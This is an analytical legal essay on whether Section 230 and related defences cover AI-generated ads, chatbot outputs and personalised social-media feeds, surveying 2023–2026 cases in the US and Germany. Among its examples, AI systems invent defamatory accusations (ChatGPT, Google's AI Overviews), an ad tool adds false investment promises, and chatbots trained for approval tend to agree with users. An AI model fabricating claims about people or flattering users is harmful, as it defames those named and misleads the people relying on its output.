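Seeborg's main example came from a Reuters journalist who tested Advantage+ Creative by requesting an advertisement asking people whether they were interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool used that line but also wrote new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system", though the journalist hadn't mentioned a proven system. According to the long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools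 would not have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

This ruling is the clearest judicial answer so far to the second premise. The sentence would not have existed without the prompt, and the judge still attributed it to Meta. But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss. The journalist's test showed what the tool could do, and nobody had yet established which words in the actual scam advertisements came from Meta.

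Nobody is likely to establish it in that case, because Seeborg dismissed the suit on 11 June. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Meta won the dismissal by using its earlier loss on authorship. Meta argued that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements to people buying shares, and a 1998 federal law bars state-law suits of that kind. Seeborg agreed, and a second judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. These dismissals did not change the March reasoning on Section 230, but they show how little a plaintiff may gain by defeating that defence.

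On the day of the first Bouck ruling, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230. Those plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the scam advertisements, not that its AI helped write them. They later amended their complaint, and on 21 May Meta asked the judge to dismiss it again, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

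Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think that Section 230 should have protected Meta in Bouck. They argue that an AI-written advertisement depends on what the advertiser types, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. Courts have protected software that suggests keywords to a dishonest advertiser, so they should also protect software that suggests sentences.

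Their argument addresses only one of the two conditions for a neutral tool. Advantage+ Creative may well treat honest and dishonest advertisers alike, but a neutral tool must also add nothing to what makes the content unlawful, and a tool that writes its own false promises fails that condition. Although the comparison with keywords is better, the advertiser chose the keywords. An advertiser who reads and approves each AI-written version has made a similar choice, but one who lets the software produce and place dozens of versions automatically has not.

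Baran and colleagues also point out that what a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether a court calls a company the creator of an advertisement or only a contributor to it. A plaintiff who accuses a company of assisting somebody else's false advertising generally has to prove that the company knew about it, but a creator can be liable under federal false-advertising law without that knowledge.

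### From repeating to inventing

The result of the test depends on the kind of output. Suppose several people use a chatbot to write about the same dentist, who has done nothing wrong.

Suppose a user writes that a dentist steals from patients and asks a chatbot to fix the punctuation. If the chatbot changes only the punctuation, the accusation is still the user's information, and Section 230 fits about as well as it does for a hosted post.

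Section 230 can protect users who pass on other people's posts, but adding new words can change that. In a 2025 Missouri case from Goldman's roundup, a state senator had added "CLOSE THE BORDER" when reposting a message that falsely identified a man as the gunman at a Super Bowl parade. The judge refused to apply Section 230 to the senator's own post. Goldman agrees that the added words were the senator's, although he thinks they were lawful.

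Another user pastes in a long online review and asks for a one-line summary. The review complains that the dentist charged for an unnecessary crown. A faithful summary may use entirely new words, but everything damaging in it still comes from the review. If the summary accuses the dentist of insurance fraud, the chatbot has added that accusation itself, which is equivalent to deleting "not" from the message about the artwork.

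Courts have already faced a similar question in cases without generative AI. Villanueva describes one in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar claims against The Source for Public Data, a company that processed public records, over inaccuracies that its own processing had allegedly produced. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns clients in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that an AI summary of user reviews may count as new content. It contrasts this with a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. Moderation affects who sees a post but does not change its wording.

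The answer is less clear when a user deliberately asks for a libel. A third user requests a news story about the dentist's conviction for fraud, and the chatbot writes one, adding a judge, a prison sentence and a quotation from a tearful patient. The user supplied the central lie and is responsible for it on any reading of the statute, but the model invented the other details.

Under Bouck's reasoning, those additions are the provider's content. The provider could reply that anyone who asks for a news story is asking for such details, and that a false report of a conviction would ruin the dentist even without them. That is fair if the details add little, but invented details often make a lie believable, which is presumably why the user wanted a news story. Much would depend on whether a court considers believability part of what makes the text unlawful.

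The last user asks only for a good dentist nearby, and the chatbot warns against this one, citing a fraud conviction. The user supplied only the topic, so any claim that the user wrote the libel fails completely. That claim had already begun to fail when the chatbot added the first harmful detail that no user had supplied.

A provider that can't attribute a reply to the user might attribute it to the people who wrote the training text, describing it as a remix of their words. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that this defense should fail when the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Her example is Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google over an AI Overview, one of the AI-written summaries in its search results. The company alleges that the overview falsely said the state attorney general had sued it, and cited sources that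 contained no such claim. Baughman represents a plaintiff in a similar case, but the statute's wording supports her, because people who wrote about solar panels or other lawsuits did not provide the information that the attorney general had sued this company.

The remaining candidate, the model itself, does not meet the statute's requirement of a "person or entity" because it is not a legal person. Treating it as one would also leave the victim with nobody to sue. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". When Section 230 protects Facebook, the victim can at least sue whoever wrote the post.

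### Two libel suits without Section 230

The best-known case of an unrequested falsehood is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to understand a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation against Washington's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, gave ChatGPT only a link, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but later it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, and described him as an embezzler. Riehl's request had mentioned neither Walters nor embezzlement.

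The court granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, a ruling made without a trial, after the exchange of evidence, when the important facts are not in dispute. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate information and Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the output. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) adds that the court saw OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that the company had been neither negligent nor malicious.

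OpenAI did not argue Section 230 when it sought that judgment. The statute does not appear in the headings or list of authorities of its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which compares the case to one about "a newspaper, book, or blog". Tran suggests that the company avoided the subject because it could win on ordinary libel law and didn't want to risk a bad precedent. The brief also quotes OpenAI's expert, who counted "generating never-before-seen content in seconds" among the core benefits of a language model. After describing its product this way, OpenAI would have a hard time persuading the same judge that somebody else provided the content.

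Google has also been fighting a libel suit without the Section 230 defence. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and other crimes. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The opinion by Adams (2026) never mentions Section 230. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication to other people, damages or "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure has to prove. For the purposes of the motion, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

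Google did use a version of the excuse on one point. Starbuck says Google's AI produced an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Google asked the judge to infer that manipulative inputs had produced this confession. Adams refused, because at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour and ask only whether his account was possible. Google's suspicion is still reasonable, because models tend to agree with what users suggest and a chatbot has no obvious source of information about its maker's motives. But even if Starbuck's questions produced the confession, that would not explain why the system accused him of crimes.

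Most suits over harm to chatbot users have also avoided the Section 230 issue so far. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that plaintiffs challenge the system's design rather than the publication of particular words, which lets courts proceed without discussing the statute. However, OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense in the Raines' suit.

### Whether the law ought to cover chatbots

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks was suing over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch suggested that when AI writes poetry or polemics, it goes beyond picking or digesting other people's content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* cites the remark as a sign that the law doesn't protect chatbots. But the remark has no legal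 force. Gorsuch was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* reports that former congressman Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, also oppose extending it to chatbots. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that when somebody challenges content ChatGPT has created, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, so Cox's reading is persuasive mainly because the text excludes from its protection anyone who helped create the information.

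Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT because it responds to users' prompts, much as a search engine does. By 2026 she read the statute differently. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. She wants a new immunity for such cases, written for generative AI.

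In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley rejected blanket immunity and argued that immunity under Section 230 depends on how a system produces its output. A system that quotes a source is closer to a search engine than one that composes its own answer is. They also warned that the rule would give companies a reason to build whatever kind of system the courts protect.

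The middle position fits the statute best because courts apply Section 230 to particular pieces of information, not to whole companies. A single reply can contain a sentence copied from the user, a quotation from a website and a crime the system made up. Providers would not necessarily win often under this approach, because the protected part is usually whatever the system copied, and people rarely pay for a chatbot to repeat their own words.

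### Appeals and bills

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes. Crowell & Moring still described it as an issue of first impression in August 2026. A week later, the Ninth Circuit made an early answer less likely when it dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection on some claims (Judge Nguyen, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company generally can't appeal as soon as a judge rejects that defence. For AI companies in the western states, a ruling like Bouck may therefore stand for years before a higher court reviews it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the Ninth Circuit's decision for weakening the law.

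Congress could settle the matter directly. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection in claims involving generative AI, but it did not become law. The bill would have treated a chatbot that repeated a user's libel word for word the same as one that invented it. Brown opposes this blanket exclusion. She accepts that most providers may fall outside the statute anyway, but she wants courts to weigh the user's role in each case and fears that small companies would withdraw useful products.

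The White House, by contrast, published a framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026 that asks Congress to stop states from penalising a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. Tran explains that such a federal law could shield developers without anyone deciding whether Section 230 applies. When a user breaks the law, it would give providers much of the protection they seek by arguing that the output only reflected the user. It would not obviously help with an output like the one about Walters, where the user did nothing unlawful.

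### How Munich judges answered the same argument

A German court, which had no Section 230 to interpret, has dealt with the excuse more directly. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a copyright suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine German songs, and OpenAI argued that users were responsible because their prompts had produced the outputs. The court rejected this argument because the prompts were simple requests for the lyrics, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for their having memorised the songs. The ruling was not final when issued. Even in the United States, Section 230 would not have protected OpenAI against a copyright claim.

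The same court's judgment of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews is closer to the American libel suits. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, someone had searched for a publisher's name and the German word for a scam. The overview began with "Yes" and then described dubious business practices. It connected the publisher to unrelated firms, although none of the cited sources contained that connection.

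Here the user had at least introduced the subject of fraud, but the court distinguished asking a question from answering it. Google relied on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that limited a search engine's duties over autocomplete suggestions. But the overview made assertions, which suggested search terms don't. The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own content because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in no source. They also reasoned that victims would otherwise have no adequate remedy, since the websites behind the overview had never made the false statements. Volokh and Baughman make the same point about American law.

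Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Munich court replied that a reader may take a self-contained statement at face value. Warnings helped OpenAI win in Georgia, but Riehl had the real complaint and didn't believe ChatGPT, whereas the Munich court found that the overview gave no indication that it might be unreliable.

The publishers won only in part. They also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions unethically, but neither overview contained that claim. The court held that Google was not responsible for a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

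The judgment granted a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that accept a company's liability for its AI's statements under different laws. In the Frankfurt case, a surgeon sued Google over an AI Overview, but the court dismissed the case because the overview was not false, PPC Land reports. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could then rule on the question.

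## What courts decided about feeds tailored to the user

Social media companies defended the excuse's third premise, about neutral tools, in court long before chatbots became popular. Their feeds use recommender algorithms, which choose which existing posts to show a user, usually based on the user's past behaviour. When a feed leads someone to extremist or dangerous posts, the company can reply that its software treats all subjects alike and only showed the user what their own behaviour suggested they wanted.

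### How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

A service such as Instagram has far more posts than anyone could look at, so its software first narrows them to a manageable set of candidates. A model trained on records of past behaviour then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, such as watch it to the end, like it, comment on it or hide it. The software combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In its simplest form, the score of post *i* is

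$$S_i=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(i)$$

where *p*ₖ(*i*) is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k* on the post, and *w*ₖ is the weight given to that action.

The user's clicks and watch time shape the predictions, but the company decides which actions to predict and how much each one counts, and those decisions can reverse a ranking. Suppose a teenager has lingered over dieting videos. The software predicts a 60 percent chance that she will finish a crash-diet video and a 20 percent chance that she would later call it worth her time. For a friend's holiday video, the figures are 35 and 70 percent. If the company ranks only by finished views, the diet video ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.35. If it gives each prediction a weight of one half, the holiday video ranks first, by 0.525 to 0.40, even though the girl's behavior hasn't changed.

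Companies change these weights. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. In 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. This removed an advantage that Facebook, rather than its users, had given to posts that made people angry.

A company that sells advertising has a reason to rank posts by how well they hold attention. According to the complaint summarised by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), advertisers pay Meta each time an advertisement appears on a screen, so Meta can sell more advertisements when people stay on Instagram longer. In a feed ranked this way, "what the user asked for" means whatever the software expects to hold the user's attention, which may not be what the user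 would choose on reflection. The user's behaviour also depends partly on the feed, because users can't click on posts it never showed them.

### Courts that accepted the neutral feed

The leading appeal is *Force v. Facebook* (2019). American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and relatives of those killed, sued Facebook under federal anti-terrorism law. They alleged that Hamas had used the site to encourage violence and that Facebook's algorithms had shown its posts to the people most likely to be interested. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show which readers, and that using software to do this more effectively is still publishing. It considered the algorithms neutral because they matched posts to users by factors that applied equally to "soccer, Picasso,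 or plumbers".

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed about the recommendations. He argued that when Facebook suggests a post or a friend, it tells the user that they in particular will like it. He reasoned that this message came from Facebook rather than Hamas, so the victims were suing over Facebook's own communication.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, decided the same summer, the user had asked for almost exactly what he got. Wesley Greer posted a question on Experience Project, a site of interest groups, about where to find heroin in Jacksonville, Florida. Another user replied, the site alerted Greer by email, and Greer bought heroin from that user. It contained fentanyl and killed him. His mother argued that the site's algorithms had steered people towards drug groups and kept them there. The site had treated the heroin group like any other group, and the Ninth Circuit held that recommendations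 and alerts help users communicate but are not content themselves.

The same reasoning has held as recommenders have become much more powerful. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered along with eight other people in a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had helped to radicalise Roof by favouring whatever held people's attention, including white-supremacist posts. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim because she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. In a passage that the Massachusetts court later quoted, Judge Allison Rushing wrote that the suit used "products liability verbiage" but really blamed Facebook for "improper content provided by others". The Supreme Court declined to review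 the decision.

Facebook's feed fits the definition of a neutral tool used in these cases fairly well. It applied one rule to lawful and unlawful posts and did not change their wording. But a single rule can predictably favour some kinds of post, as Facebook's weight for the angry-face reaction did. The courts asked whether the company had contributed to what made the posts unlawful. They did not find that it had no influence on which posts people saw, which would have to be true for the feed to have only reflected the user.

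A practical argument still supports these rulings. Any service with more than one post has to put something first, so if choosing an order made a company responsible for the posts, Section 230 would protect hardly any modern website. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the same result.

### When the recommendation is the company's own speech

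Nylah Anderson died in 2021, aged ten, after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's "For You Page", the app's personalised feed. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok*.

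The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month about Florida and Texas laws restricting content moderation. The Supreme Court had reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech. It read Section 230 as protecting a company only from liability for other people's speech.

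The judges also noted that the algorithm used Nylah's age and other data about her, not only what she had done online. They suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video with TikTok's search function, because TikTok would then have looked more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of one.

A feed may be a platform's "own expression" without being its "own information." A newspaper expresses itself by choosing what goes on its front page, but the reporters still wrote the articles. Section 230 also protects companies acting as publishers, and choosing what to publish is most of what a publisher does. Katzmann's narrower argument avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns the message that a recommendation adds.

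In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to the platform's own standards. A company that says its feed only reflects the user therefore weakens its claim that the feed is its constitutionally protected expression. If it emphasises its own editorial judgment instead, it can no longer say that the user was responsible for the selection.

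### The Buffalo shooting

New York's courts have considered both defences. In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued many companies, alleging in *Patterson v. Meta* and related cases that addictive, personalised feeds had helped to radicalise him. A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024, but a mid-level appeals court dismissed them in 2025 by three votes to two, mainly under Section 230. The majority rejected the reasoning in *Anderson* and added that the companies would win even if the recommendations counted as their own speech, because the First Amendment would protect that speech.

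On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but gave a different reason for Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Reddit. According to Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, the court found that the suits did not show the shooting to be "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how those companies had designed and run their platforms. It rejected the claims against Amazon and several other services on other grounds. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who thought the families had alleged enough to continue. They pointed to Gendron's diary, where he called himself an online "addict" whose mental health had badly deteriorated.

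The final ruling therefore supports the neutral-tool premise less than the decision it upheld does. It concerns how far a company is responsible when someone else commits a murder, which bears on the excuse's fourth premise. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) describes the wider questions about corporate liability and free expression as unresolved.

### Suing over the design instead

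Some plaintiffs avoid the dispute about recommendations by suing over a feature that would be dangerous whatever other users posted. The model for such claims is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at well over 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which showed the phone's speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that the company knew this and kept the filter.

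The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply. The parents accused Snap of breaking a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. The filter showed only the user's own speed, which is about as literally as software can reflect a user, but it was still Snap's product. Because the ruling reversed an early dismissal, it did not decide whether the design had caused the crash.

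Two judges in California then applied this idea to thousands of claims that social media had harmed children. Carolyn Kuhl handles the state cases in Los Angeles, and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers handles the federal cases. In October 2023 Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims but allowed a negligence claim, because the plaintiffs had described features that could harm a child regardless of what the posts contained.

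A month later Gonzalez Rogers asked, for each alleged defect, whether a company could fix it without changing how it published other people's posts. If it could, Section 230 did not bar the claim. She allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls, appearance-altering filters and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, the lack of default limits on session length, and algorithms that learn from a user's behaviour and promote compulsive use.

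In April 2026 the Massachusetts court drew the line elsewhere. The state's attorney general had sued Meta over four groups of features on Instagram:

- about forty types of notification, switched on by default
- a feed that never ends and videos that start by themselves
- posts and live videos that soon disappear, so that users fear missing something
- rewards that arrive unpredictably, including a deliberate delay before new posts appear, which the state compared to a slot machine

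The state also accused Meta of misleading the public about Instagram's safety and about how well it kept out children under 13.

Meta argued that all this concerned how it published other people's posts. Justice Dalila Wendlandt acknowledged in her opinion that the word "publisher" can support that reading, so the court turned to the history of the law. Congress passed Section 230 after two libel cases from the early internet. CompuServe had escaped liability for a newsletter it did not review, whereas Prodigy had faced liability for a bulletin-board post because it removed some offensive messages and so looked like a publisher. Congress wanted to stop companies from being punished for moderating. The court concluded from this history and the older law of libel that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it is based both on the company spreading information and on what that information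 contains.

The claims over Instagram's features did not meet the second condition. The alleged harm came from how Meta kept children on the app, not from the content of any particular post, and the deception claims concerned Meta's own statements. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so it does not establish that the features are addictive. According to News From The States, the ruling was the first by a state's highest court to hold that Section 230 does not shield a company from complaints about such features.

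Two courts applied different tests to the endless feed and reached different results. Gonzalez Rogers protected it because removing it would change how a company publishes posts. The Massachusetts court did not protect it, because the state's complaint did not concern the posts' contents.

### Whether design claims are about content in disguise

A common objection to these suits is that an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if the posts interest them, so a claim about scrolling is partly a claim about posts. Meta made this argument when it tried to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, it maintained that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not the platforms.

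The objection is right about causation, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Plaintiffs often bring claims that depend on a publication without blaming anyone for its message. The Massachusetts opinion cites a case in which Amazon published a seller's listing for a defective product. The buyer would not have bought the product without the listing, but the claim was about selling a dangerous item, and the court did not treat Amazon as a publisher. Similarly, a slot machine that never paid out would attract nobody, but its maker still designs the schedule of payouts.

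Other design claims fail because they are actually about content moderation. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), parents whose children had died after attempting choking challenges sued TikTok and YouTube over their tools for reporting dangerous videos. They argued that the tools were defective because the companies kept rejecting valid reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the claims under Section 230. A reporting button is a feature, but the parents' complaint was that the companies had left harmful videos online, and the law protects a decision not to remove a post.

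A useful check is to replace the posts in a complaint with harmless ones and see whether the wrong remains. The speed filter would be just as dangerous if nobody posted anything, and notifications about harmless posts could still wake a child at two in the morning. But nothing would remain of the complaint in *M.P.* if Roof's feed had been harmless, and the parents in *Bogard* would have had nothing to report.

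Checking whether a complaint would still apply if the content were different works less well for a recommender trained to hold attention. Such software might keep one child awake with football clips and lead another to videos about self-harm. Only the first complaint would still apply with different videos, although both concern the same ranking formula. Many plaintiffs suffer both kinds of harm, so a jury has to separate the effect of the scrolling from the effect of the content.

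The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* says the Massachusetts ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. The worry about limits is reasonable, because lawyers can describe almost any publishing decision as a feature, and the ruling gives them a strong reason to do so. But "eliminates" goes too far. A person libelled by an Instagram user still could not sue Meta there, and a suit like *Force* would still face Section 230 because the harm came from what Hamas posted.

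### The 2026 verdicts and settlement

Juries began to decide such cases in March 2026. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms for children and by exploiting young users. It imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state relied heavily on Meta's public statements, and Section 230 offers little protection for those because Meta made them itself.

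A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had started using YouTube and Instagram as a small child. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. The judge had told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos the woman had seen, so the verdict is a finding that the platforms' negligent design harmed her.

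The companies asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, and she refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026; Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). No appeals court appears to have reviewed the Los Angeles or New Mexico verdict yet. An appeal in Los Angeles would probably depend on the argument that the case was really about content, since the jury could follow its instructions only if a child's compulsion to scroll can be separated from what she scrolled through.

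New Mexico has since taken Meta to trial again, in a data privacy case that has no direct bearing on feeds. After a jury found that Meta had misrepresented its practices, the state asked the judge for $35 billion to $40 billion in penalties, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Meta argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion.

The largest sum so far came from a settlement reached before a verdict. In August four states took Meta to trial in federal court in California, demanding $1.4 trillion (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026). The trial lasted about a week, and on 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). That maximum is a little over 1 percent of the four states' demand.

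Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The Nevada Independent reports that Nevada will get at least $178 million over ten years and another $6 million for data-sharing violations, but its total could reach $261 million if companies such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar settlements. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures for teenagers.

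The settlement left the reach of Section 230 undecided. It shows that Meta preferred to pay a very large sum rather than risk a judgment, even though its legal defence had worked in *Force* and *M.P.* and no higher court had yet rejected it in the federal litigation.

### Whether the Supreme Court will step in

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers recommendations, the question it left open in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Field (2026) reports in *High Court Won't Hear Meta Appeal In Vt. AG Suit* that the Court declined in May 2026 to hear Meta's appeal in a Vermont suit over addictive design. That appeal concerned whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction over Meta, not Section 230.

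Meta has since asked the Court to take up Section 230 directly. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August over a suit by Nevada, raises both the statute and the First Amendment. Nevada joined the settlement later that month, which may leave the Court nothing to decide in that case. Meta also petitioned against the Massachusetts ruling, arguing that the state is trying to hold it accountable for third-party content, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have agreed to hear either case.

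Courts differ on how far Section 230 protects tailored feeds and on how soon a company can get a ruling. Massachusetts lets a company appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence, so the state's highest court ruled before any trial. The Ninth Circuit generally does not, and Stanciuc notes that its August ruling let about 2,400 addiction suits go ahead without deciding how far the statute reaches. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services large and small will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits over user speech before they can use the defence.

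### From choosing posts to writing them

A chatbot's provider can rely less on these precedents than Facebook could. In *Force*, *Dyroff* and *M.P.*, someone outside the company wrote the harmful words, and the courts protected the company from liability for passing them on. If Greer had asked a chatbot where to find heroin and the model had composed an answer, the provider would not have been passing on a dealer's post.

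The reasoning that defeated the plaintiff in *M.P.* is also much weaker when applied to chatbots. She failed because she could not explain what was wrong with the algorithm without referring to what other people had posted. Someone harmed by a chatbot can refer to the content, because the system the provider designed also produced the words. That plaintiff may not need to separate design from content, although many will do so anyway to keep Section 230 out of the case.

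Providers could cite the remark about search in *Anderson*, since a chatbot, like a search engine, usually waits for a question, whereas TikTok chose a video that Nylah Anderson had not requested. The comparison is fair as to who started the exchange, but the Third Circuit was referring to a search that returns other people's videos, and a chatbot composes its own answer.

Feeds and chatbots both personalise their output. A feed adjusts to clicks and watch time, and a chatbot adjusts to the conversation and sometimes to saved memories. In both, the user supplies the data and the company decides how to use it. The weights in a feed's ranking formula and the reward model that a provider uses to train a chatbot both represent what the company wants more of. A feed that ranks for attention and a chatbot trained for approval can each give users more of what they already respond to, but users did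 not choose either goal.

*Moody* left open the question of feeds that respond only to a user's behaviour, with no standards of their own. Such a feed may be possible, but a chatbot cannot respond only to its user, because it could not produce a sentence without the weights its provider trained.

The Buffalo ruling applies more easily to generative systems, and it favours providers. New York's highest court held that the companies could not have been expected to foresee a massacre, so it did not need to decide who had written or selected the posts. A provider can make the same argument even if its chatbot wrote every word of a conversation with a future gunman. But the conversation may contain much clearer warnings than a record of clicks does, which would weaken the argument.

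## When a chatbot counts as a defective product

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. It gives people harmed by a chatbot a claim that avoids the excuse that the system "only reflected the user," because a court can consider whether the system's design was unreasonably dangerous without deciding who began the exchange or whose words the output contained.

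General Motors lost a comparable argument in 1968, in *Larsen v. General Motors*. A head-on collision had pushed the steering column of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair into his head. The company argued that the car's design had not caused the collision, but a federal appeals court let him sue because manufacturers know that cars crash and can design them to reduce injuries. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries that a reasonable design would have prevented, even if the driver is to blame for the crash.

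In the same way, a user may bring a delusion or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and the plaintiff then claims that a reasonably designed system would have left the user less badly off. Showing that these thoughts began with the user is no longer a complete answer to that claim. What the user did still matters, since the plaintiff must prove that the defect contributed to the injury, and a court may reduce the damages for the user's own fault.

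Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim. Strict product liability, unlike negligence, can hold even a careful company liable. This difference matters less in design disputes, because jurors can hardly judge a design without asking what a sensible designer would have done. Strict liability still helps plaintiffs, partly because some states require the manufacturer to justify its design.

### Product, service or expression

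Strict liability covers only products, so providers dispute that a chatbot is one. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatements, summaries of American law that many courts follow. Its Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. The Restatement (Third), from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property" but includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them similarly. ChatGPT is intangible, it runs on distant servers, and many people use it without paying.

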